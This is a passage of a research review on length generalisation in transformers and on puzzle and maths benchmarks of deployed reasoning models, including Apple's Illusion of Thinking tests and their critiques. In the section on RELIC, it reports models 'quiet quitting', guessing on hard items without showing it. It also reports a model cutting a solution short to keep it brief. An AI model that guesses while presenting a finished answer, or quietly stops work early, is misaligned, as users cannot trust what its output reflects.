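The four training sets contained about the same number of digits in total, so the last model did best because its examples were longer. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) theoretically separates the effects of the number and length of examples. With more examples, a model identifies the rule more reliably, while the length of the examples determines how far it can extend the rule. Training must also include short examples. In a counting task, models trained on a range of lengths were almost perfect at twice the longest training length, but those trained on a single length did not generalise at all.

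### The RASP-L conjecture

These remedies help with some tasks and not others, and Zhou, Bradley and colleagues proposed a rule for predicting which. They used RASP, a small programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops, and each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

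They conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs if it meets three conditions:

1. A single transformer can carry out the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes how.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

DataAlchemy's length test violates the third condition, since "stop after four letters" fits all of its training data.

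Models are predicted to copy strings longer than those in training if every symbol is different, but not if the strings contain only a's and b's. When every symbol is different, a short RASP-L program can find the symbol it has just written in the original and write the one that came next. Models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. With only a's and b's, the last symbol written doesn't show where the program is in the original. The program would have to calculate its position, which RASP-L doesn't allow, and the trained models failed on longer strings. Of the seven tasks tested, models handled longer problems well on the four with short RASP-L programs but not on the three without.

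The researchers wrote the programs by hand, which is a weakness because failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues claim only that RASP-L is useful for prediction, not that trained networks contain these programs.

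### From conjecture to theorem

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with a fully defined language, C-RASP. Its programs count the positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract or compare the counts. A C-RASP program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the counts, so the theory predicts that transformers will succeed at this task on strings longer than those in training. It predicts that they will fail to decide whether the number of a's is even, because no C-RASP program can do so.

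Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that prefers simple networks and matches the target on all inputs up to length n/2. If a C-RASP program exists for the target, then for large enough n the learner is also right on all inputs up to length n.

They also proved that some tasks lie outside this class. If one person holds the first half of an input of length N and another has to continue from it, the first person needs to send only about log N bits for any task in the class. Copying an arbitrary row of N bits requires sending all N. A similar argument shows that adding n-digit numbers is also outside the class. This fits the failures on ordinary addition, and it doesn't contradict the successes, which relied on index hints or on position schemes that the theory doesn't cover.

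Experiments supported the predictions. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. On 17 simple formal languages, the models succeeded on the 13 that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the theory.

The theorem doesn't specify how long the training examples have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no general method can compute that length, and gives an exponential bound for a restricted version of C-RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the exponential growth to polynomial growth by measuring the strings in compressed form, and still describes C-RASP as the most predictive account available. An experimenter who sees a model fail on a task that has a C-RASP program therefore can't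 tell from the theory whether slightly longer training examples would have been enough.

### The same training, different results

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing only the order of the data, or stopping the same run at a different time, also made a large difference. This training can therefore produce the reported 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums, but it does not do so reliably.

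In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured the variation across 200 runs at each model size. The models trained on reversed addition with index hints, using numbers of up to 35 digits, and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that generalised well and one that generalised poorly. The probability of success rose gradually with model size, even where the most common result jumped suddenly. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error, so the stricter scoring did not create them.

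If 30% of runs succeed at a given model size, a researcher who trains one model will most likely see it fail and may conclude that models of this size can't do the task. Even with three runs, all three will fail about a third of the time. A researcher who trains ten models and reports the best will see at least one success 97% of the time, and readers may think the method is reliable. An average can also mislead, since 50% might mean that every run gets half of the sums right or that half of the runs get nearly all of them right.

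A failure is much more informative when there are enough runs. In these experiments, one-layer networks were perfect on the training lengths but never generalised to longer problems at any width tested. Some three-layer networks did generalise, even at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded.

This variation also occurs outside arithmetic. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Most six-layer networks applied the grammatical rule to every test sentence, but some never did. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia language model, with ten sets of starting weights for each, and found that some abilities appear suddenly and at random points in training.

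### State-space models with an external memory

A transformer can look back at everything in its input. A state-space model instead reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, so it needs less computation to process long texts. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model with such a memory must fail on problems beyond some length, even with an unlimited chain of thought. With a fixed number of internal states, the model can produce only a limited number of different answers, while the number of possible sums keeps growing as the numbers being added get longer.

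Their October 2025 study got around this limit by giving the models an external memory to read from. To add two numbers, the model moves a pointer to the last digit of each. It reads both digits, writes their sum and the carry, and moves the pointers one place to the left. At the end it reads back the digits it wrote and puts them in the usual order. A state-space model called Mamba, trained on numbers of up to 5 digits, added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A transformer trained on the same material did not generalize to longer numbers.

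Results on other tasks were more mixed. The table shows the largest problem on which each model scored above 5%, and the model's accuracy on it. Training covered sizes up to 10, or 8 disks for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Model | Multiplying by one digit | Multiplying by two digits | Logical graph | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 nodes (98%) | 12 disks (49%) |
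| LSTM and GRU (older recurrent networks) | 500 digits (100%) | 100 digits (100%) | 1,000 nodes (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Pythia (transformer) | 20 digits (79%) | 14 digits (12%) | 1,000 nodes (5%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Mistral (transformer) | 13 digits (25%) | 20 digits (33%) | 500 nodes (9%) | 8 disks (100%) |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one rod to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so it grows from 255 moves for 8 disks to 4,095 for 12. Mamba has to write over 385,000 tokens for 12 disks, and one wrong token makes the solution count as a failure. The 49% also comes from the best of ten runs. Results varied widely between runs, even though each got at least 99.75% of the individual tokens right.

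The choice of procedure also mattered. When Malach and colleagues taught a recursive method for the same puzzle, with training on up to 7 disks, Mamba reached only 8. The LSTM did better with this method and solved 83% of puzzles with 9 disks.

The researchers generated the correct sequence of thoughts and pointer movements for each training problem and trained the models to reproduce it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can repeat a procedure it was taught on problems far longer than those in training, but it does not show that a model can discover one. Mamba needed the external memory to handle longer numbers. It could also learn 5-digit addition without the memory, or by sending both numbers to a calculator in a single command, but it then generalized little or not at all to longer numbers. When it had to predict the memory's replies itself, it did poorly even on 5-digit sums.

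The pointers help because each step of a 1,000-digit sum looks much like a step of a 5-digit sum. This is close to the condition in Liang and colleagues' theorem that every step of a new task must be familiar. The growing record of earlier steps may be part of why transformers do worse, but it can't be the whole reason, because each layer of the Mistral model could attend to only the last 512 tokens and the model still did poorly on longer problems.

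Malach and colleagues also trained Mamba and Pythia, each with 1.4 billion parameters, to repair small computer programs. Pythia did better on small programs when both models learned from an existing coding agent. Mamba did better on programs larger than those in training, provided it had learned to repeatedly run the code and edit a few files.

### What a failure can be blamed on

A model may fail on longer problems because of its architecture. The proof about fixed memory applies to state-space models however they are trained, and the repeated failure of one-layer transformers on addition also suggests an architectural limit. But these limits apply to particular designs under particular conditions, and adding an external memory or two more layers can remove them.

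In many other cases, the training recipe is at fault. Zhou, Alon and colleagues went from failure to near-perfect addition without making the transformer larger. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% on 100-digit sums, better than one with 268 million, so the failures aren't simply due to a network being too small. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that one can build a transformer to copy strings of any chosen length, but training on shorter strings is unlikely to produce one that works on longer ones.

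Generalizing from small transformers to language models in general is much harder. A deployed model has seen numbers of many lengths, can usually write out its work and may have access to code. If a small transformer can't add 50-digit numbers in a single pass, that is a reason to test deployed models for the same weakness, but it doesn't show that they have it.

A model that can divide its reasoning into segments may also not need to handle ever longer inputs. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes large extensions in length as still hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning. Its models solve Sudoku puzzles in segments that stay about as long as those in training, while the total amount of reasoning grows by orders of magnitude. The paper treats this as a much easier problem than length generalisation.

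## Puzzles with a difficulty setting, given to deployed models

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) is the best-known attempt to find the length at which deployed models break down. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that take more moves to solve as pieces are added. Accuracy fell to near zero past a certain size. Critics replied the same month that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others required very long answers. Later experiments examined the puzzles more closely to find out what had caused the failures.

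### The four puzzles

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, described above. In Checker Jumping, red checkers on the left of a row must swap places with blue checkers on the right. The row has one empty square, and a checker can only slide forward into it or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving the top ones.

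| Puzzle | Length of the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | starting at 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | around n = 4 (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | 11 moves for three pairs | mostly from three pairs |
| Blocks World, n blocks | roughly proportional to n | by 30 blocks |

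Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on and DeepSeek-R1, with their non-reasoning counterparts. They also tested o3-mini at two effort settings and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model attempted puzzles of each size about 25 times without tools. A simulator checked every move. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it wrong.

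On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. This drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude.

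On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early in its chain of thought and then went on to try wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found correct solutions late, and past the point where accuracy collapsed it found none. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

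"The Illusion of Thinking" uses puzzles partly to avoid contamination, but the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks. According to an appendix, standard solutions to all four puzzles are probably in the training data. The paper's explanation for why Claude got about 100 moves into a ten-disk tower but only about 4 moves into an 11-move river crossing is that large river crossings may be rare on the web. The test therefore measures how well a model handles larger versions of puzzles it has probably seen, rather than strictly unfamiliar problems.

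### Crossings with no solution

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, identifies the clearest mistake. Under these rules, a three-person boat can't get more than five pairs across. The original test used that boat for six or more pairs, so models scored zero on problems that have no solution.

The revised version of the Apple paper covers only crossings with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that larger puzzles need a bigger boat, which changes the puzzles' structure. They also reply that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 moves. That reply is sound, and the impossible items don't account for the main result.

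In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in July 2025 with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable crossings and gave the model ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, for which the puzzle is solvable with at most three pairs, so the earlier failures at three pairs may have been specific to the models Apple tested. With a four-person boat, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. The hardest puzzles for it had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

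The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-person boat makes the puzzle easy. One pair can stay on board and ferry the others over, one pair at a time, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. The same two trips repeat until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. A three-person boat can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and find one of the few safe orders. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Still, Gemini reliably wrote out nearly 200 moves, which suggests that length alone doesn't make these models fail.

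### Output limits

Lawsen's other main objection is that long solutions may not fit within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to write out the solution for 12 disks but not 13. The original test included taller towers, which the revised version drops.

The collapse came much earlier, however. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and argues that the models chose to stop. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". If a model could continue the pattern but stops to keep its answer short, a score of zero is weak evidence about its reasoning.

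This probably explains some of the failures on tall towers, but not most of those Shojaee and colleagues describe. An answer that only stopped early would contain no wrong moves, but the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They asked Gemini for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, then gave it the resulting position in a new prompt. This kept each answer short, but Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

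Lawsen also criticised the Blocks World prompt for asking for the shortest solution. Finding a solution is easy, but no known method quickly finds the shortest one in general. The simulator accepted any valid solution, but the prompt didn't state this. The revised paper's prompt no longer asks for the shortest solution.

### How small errors add up

A model that understood the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would still fail on tall towers if it occasionally slipped. Suppose it gets each move right with probability p, whatever came before. The chance of a flawless solution with m moves is then

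P = pᵐ

Ten disks need 1,023 moves, so a model that is right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of getting through. These are the chances for other sizes and levels of accuracy:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.5% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 73% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 53% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 28% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 8% | 60% |
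| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 36% |

The fall at seven or eight disks looks sudden because the graph's horizontal axis counts disks, though nothing about the model changes there in this calculation. To move a tower with one more disk, the solver moves the smaller tower out of the way, moves the largest disk, and moves the smaller tower back on top. Each added disk therefore means the chance of success is squared and then multiplied by p. A success rate of 90% falls slowly at first, but 30% drops to about 9% with one more disk and to less than 1% with another.

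The results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this account quite well. It solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to an error on about 0.7% of moves. The same error rate predicts a 3.3% success rate with nine disks. At that rate, there is a 43% chance that all 25 attempts would fail, so this account is enough to explain the reported collapse at nine disks.

Claude's results fit a steady error rate less well. If its first error with ten disks came at around move 100, its error rate was about 1% per move, and it should have solved about 73% of five-disk towers. It solved nearly all of them. With twelve disks, its first error came before move 50, although a steady error rate would again put it at around move 100. An average of 100 moves over 25 attempts is uncertain by about 20 either way, so this difference is probably not just noise. Claude seems to have made more errors per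 move on taller towers.

Rare errors on individual moves can't explain the near-zero scores on the river-crossing puzzles. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would get 11 in a row right 98.9% of the time. To score near zero, it would have to get roughly one move in four wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out compounding error by running R1 at temperature zero. At this setting the model always chooses the most likely next token, instead of picking at random among likely tokens and sometimes getting a bad one. R1 still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But temperature zero removes only the errors caused by random sampling. If the most likely token at some step is wrong, the model will make that mistake every time. There is also only one standard tower of each height, so repeated attempts at temperature zero should give more or less the same answer, which means the result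 at eight disks rests on a single solution.

Other tests would more clearly distinguish slips from a failure to plan. An experimenter could give the model correct positions from the middle of a solution and ask for one move at a time. If it is nearly always right, it can choose the correct moves and fails only because there are so many of them. The experimenter could also let the model continue after a mistake, since the Tower of Hanoi can be solved from any position, or ask for the same move many times. Correct answers will outnumber random slips, whereas a failure to plan will keep producing the same wrong move.

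### Giving the model the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues expected that following a given algorithm would be much easier than finding a solution. When giving models the algorithm made no difference for the Tower of Hanoi, critics objected that the models had probably memorised it already. Lawsen's experiment supports this objection. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable percentage.

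The revised Apple paper responds with results on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where providing the algorithm didn't help either. But the pseudocode in that prompt is a backtracking search that tries every legal move in turn and goes back when it gets stuck, with no guidance on which moves are good. A model that follows it still has to do the whole search, so this experiment doesn't show that models fail when they "only" have to carry out prescribed steps.

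The Tower of Hanoi result does show that the models can't reliably carry out a known procedure. They could write a program to solve the puzzle, and they were given the procedure, but they still couldn't list the moves correctly. Shojaee and colleagues don't count the program as a success because such programs are common in training data, and they compare writing one to asking to use software in a maths exam. They are right that a famous program is weak evidence of understanding, but, as with the logical formulas in the circuit benchmark, a correct program makes it less likely that the model misunderstood the task.

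### Moving one disk at a time

Two experiments suggest that a model can know the program for solving a puzzle without knowing what to do next from a given position. In October 2025, Su, Marques and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated Tower of Hanoi (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*). The models used a tool to move one disk at a time. The software blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each move, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks themselves.

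The models collapsed at smaller sizes this way than when they wrote the whole solution at once, even though it should have helped. They kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated what they had done there before. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier continuation about 40% of the time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw something similar when two copies of Gemini took turns. The pair struggled with four or more disks, mostly making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

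Compounding error can't explain this, because a wrong but legal move only makes the solution longer. The models apparently lacked a reliable way to choose the next move. Su and colleagues make the broader claim that models that appear to reason are largely following high-probability patterns, but their experiment is too limited to support it. They ran each condition once, on one puzzle, and did not test the tool with the reasoning versions of the models.

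### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move was a separate call to the model. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and the model had to write the next move and the new position.

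How much planning the puzzle requires depends on the strategy. For an even number of disks, a simple rule is enough. Every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg to the right, returning to the first peg after the last. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A model that follows this rule doesn't need to plan and can't get stuck repeating earlier positions.

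Even so, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 mistakes over the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had the model answer each step several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

They used k = 3. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the vote then goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the whole run has a 99.9% chance of success. With k = 2, that chance would be only about 35%.

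This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true. On some steps the model was wrong much more often than average, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. The software discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because these were wrong more often. Discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The run is strong evidence that models can fail the Tower of Hanoi because small errors accumulate. The error rate for a single step stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew, and small models without reasoning training did about as well on single steps as some more advanced ones. But the software around the model divided up the task, passed the position from one call to the next and corrected errors, and the prompt supplied the plan. An unaided model in the Apple test had to do all of this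 itself.

### When the same step keeps going wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD*, a study from EPFL and Apple published in March, that this condition does not hold in Checker Jumping. They too gave the models the optimal strategy and asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting position.

In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. Suppose it is wrong 60% of the time on one of those steps, always with the same wrong answer. Sampling until one answer leads by 3 votes then picks the right answer only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for asking once, and requiring a larger lead lowers the 23% further.

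The models usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, so the errors have little to do with planning. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out one R from a long row of R's, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a B to a row of B's. The small transformers in Zhou, Bradley and colleagues' experiments similarly failed to copy long strings of a's and b's. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, which might remove much of the difficulty, but they haven't tested it.

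Their own remedy, LEAD, makes the model look ahead when its answers to a step disagree. It writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. The software discards any forecast that contradicts a move already made, and the remaining forecasts vote on the next move. These are the success rates:

| Model and checkers per colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
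|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzles with 14 and 16 checkers but rarely or never those with 13, 15 and 17. This pattern doesn't fit a steady error rate, which would make each larger puzzle harder than the last. Someone who had tested only 13 and 15 checkers would have reported a collapse, even though the model could solve the larger puzzle with 16.

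Looking ahead helps because whether the model gets a step right depends on where it starts. On the hardest step with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. It could evidently do the step, so even repeated failure on a single prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

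LEAD uses many tokens. For 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million per solution, or about 36,000 per move. GPT-5.2 ran at a low effort setting, so its results are not the best it could have achieved.

### Grammars instead of move lists

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from Tal Linzen's group at New York University, found a similar collapse in a test that avoids some of the objections to the Apple puzzles. It gave models a randomly generated grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar can produce the string. The answer is a single word, so models don't have to write out a long list of moves. The grammars are new, although many textbooks teach methods for solving this kind of problem.

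A very small grammar might have these four rules:

S → A B, B → A C, A → x, C → y

Starting from S, the rules give A B, then A A C, and finally x x y, so the string "xxy" belongs to the language and "xyx" doesn't. The grammars in the test had up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. With many rules, a solver has to consider a large number of ways to divide the string.

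The group tested eight models in spring 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing, on the larger grammars. The reasoning models also used fewer tokens as the problems got harder. Where the researchers could read the chain of thought, they saw models use a proper method on easy items and guess on hard ones. They call this "quiet quitting" because a user who sees only the final answer can't tell that the model guessed.

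The near-chance scores on the largest problems are unsurprising. Petty and colleagues calculate that the chain of thought has to grow at least in proportion to G · ℓ^1.7, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, that is nearly 390,000 steps, up to an unspecified constant factor. A standard parsing method could take 62.5 million. The prompt also requires a final "Yes" or "No", so a model that can't finish has to guess or break the instructions.

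The falling token counts are more informative because they show that the drop in effort in the Apple experiments was not just a reaction to long move lists. They also mean that a score near chance may measure how long a model keeps trying as well as what it could work out. One way to separate the two would be to reward or prompt the model to continue and see whether its accuracy recovers.

### Newer models

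The models in the original Apple test date from early 2025 or before. In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*) that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". Apple didn't make its researchers available for interviews.

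Bubeck may well be right. A quirk of training could explain why models cut their thinking short, and a small gain in accuracy per move would allow much longer solutions. In the table above, raising that accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate for eight disks from 8% to 77%. But he works for the company that makes the models, and the article reports no test results to support his claim. A limited search found no independent rerun of the Apple puzzles on GPT-5.5 or later models. LEAD comes closest, but it tested GPT-5.2, an earlier model, and included the strategy in the prompt.

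In the same article, Linzen says that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not one calls this reasoning. A rerun could test that, but the four puzzles and their solutions have been widely discussed since June 2025, so developers could easily have trained newer models on them. Starting the Tower of Hanoi from an arbitrary legal position instead of a full stack would keep the rules the same while making a memorised list of moves much less useful.

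## Familiar problems with changed names, numbers or rules

An experimenter can alter a puzzle that a model probably knows by using an unusual starting position and keeping the rules the same. Paired tests apply this idea systematically by giving a model each problem in a familiar form and an altered one. If the two forms are equally hard apart from their familiarity, the drop in score estimates how much the model relied on familiarity. The method suits deployed models because experimenters don't need access to the training data. They only need a good reason to think that the familiar form is much more common in it than the altered one.

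What a drop means depends on what the experimenter changed:

| What changes | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The surface | random strings in place of the names in a puzzle | whether the model needs the familiar words |
| The values, or the facts given | new prices in a shopping problem, or an irrelevant remark | whether the model works out the answer from the facts that matter |
| The rules | addition in base 9 | whether the model can adapt a familiar procedure |

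An experimenter also has to count changes in both directions. Suppose a solver gets one question in ten wrong at random, whether the question is original or altered. In 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions, about 90 will go from right to wrong, which looks like fragility. But about 90 others will go from wrong to right, so overall accuracy doesn't drop.

### New numbers in school mathematics

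The best-known test of new values came from Apple in October 2024. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates, with variables for the names and numbers and conditions that keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in the prompt. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that was meant to be irrelevant. These are some of the scores:

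| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

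The extra clauses are weak evidence for this, because they make the problem harder for anyone. For example, one question is about the price of a phone call that gets cheaper after 10 minutes. The hardest version adds a second price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on bills over $10.

### Chance and larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much a model's score varied between the 50 sets of altered questions. For Gemma2-9b, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published by ICLR Blogposts, that chance alone produces such variation. If a model gets each of 100 questions right with probability p, the standard deviation of its score in percentage points is

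√(100 · p · (1 − p))

At Gemma's average of 79.1%, this comes to 4.1 points. The reported standard deviation is 3.0, so the scores varied less than the formula predicts, probably because some templates are easy in every version and others hard in every version.

In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a true reasoner who can solve a question should also solve every renamed version of it, so the variation itself counts against the models. That is true of a perfect solver, but by this standard any careless mistake is evidence against reasoning. People make such mistakes too, though Mirzadeh and colleagues believe people make very few on questions this easy.

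Chance also affects the score on the original questions, because there are only 100 of them. Gemma's 87% is compatible with a true accuracy from 79% to 92%. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the altered questions and one did significantly better. The researchers found weak evidence of a real drop when they considered all the models together.

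Two of those four significant results are doubtful because Apple's table may repeat some scores by mistake. For five pairs of models, the base version and the version tuned to follow instructions have identical scores on the altered questions, down to the standard deviation. Llama3-8b and its tuned version scored 61% and 74% on the original questions, yet both have 74.6% on the altered ones. Gemma-7b and its tuned version scored 50% and 33% on the original questions, and both have 25.6% on the altered ones. A copying error would explain why Llama3-8b seems to gain 14 points and Gemma-7b to lose 24.

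Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the individual answers, so they had to treat the original and altered questions as unrelated samples, which gives up the main advantage of pairs. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and compared each question with its own variants:

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ · (1 if altered) + template effect

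The template effect accounts for some questions being easier than others, and b₁ measures the change between the two forms. b₁ differed significantly from zero for 8 of the 20 models. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 20 would do so by chance, so some of these models probably have a real weakness. But Apple's hypothesis was about language models in general, and most of the models showed no clear change.

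Part of the change may come from larger numbers. Apple's example template is based on a question about 62 toys, but it draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't generate the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all three sums in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the original question's and 82.1% with Apple's. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was under one point.

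Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the altered questions tend to have larger numbers across the whole dataset. When they added the size of the numbers to their statistical model, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight language models. This doesn't prove that larger numbers caused those four drops. Alterations and larger numbers tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to estimate separately.

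Arithmetic errors explain less of the drop for Gemma2-9b. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 98.9% of the calculations in its tuned version's written solutions were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3% on the altered questions. If a question takes four calculations, the extra errors account for about 2 of the 8 points. Długosz and colleagues also found that large numbers had little effect on Gemma2-9b, and they see no better explanation for its drop than learned patterns. But the drop was no longer significant when they reworded the worked examples in the prompt.

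### Facts that may or may not matter

Adding an irrelevant clause to the questions made all 25 models do significantly worse, a drop that chance can't explain. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

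Some of these clauses are more ambiguous than the one about kiwis. Another question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A reader could reasonably think the donation is meant to affect the answer, since otherwise the "if" has no purpose. But o1-preview also made a plain mistake on a question that gave today's prices, mentioned that they had been 10% lower last year, and asked what Liam should pay now. The model took 10% off today's prices.

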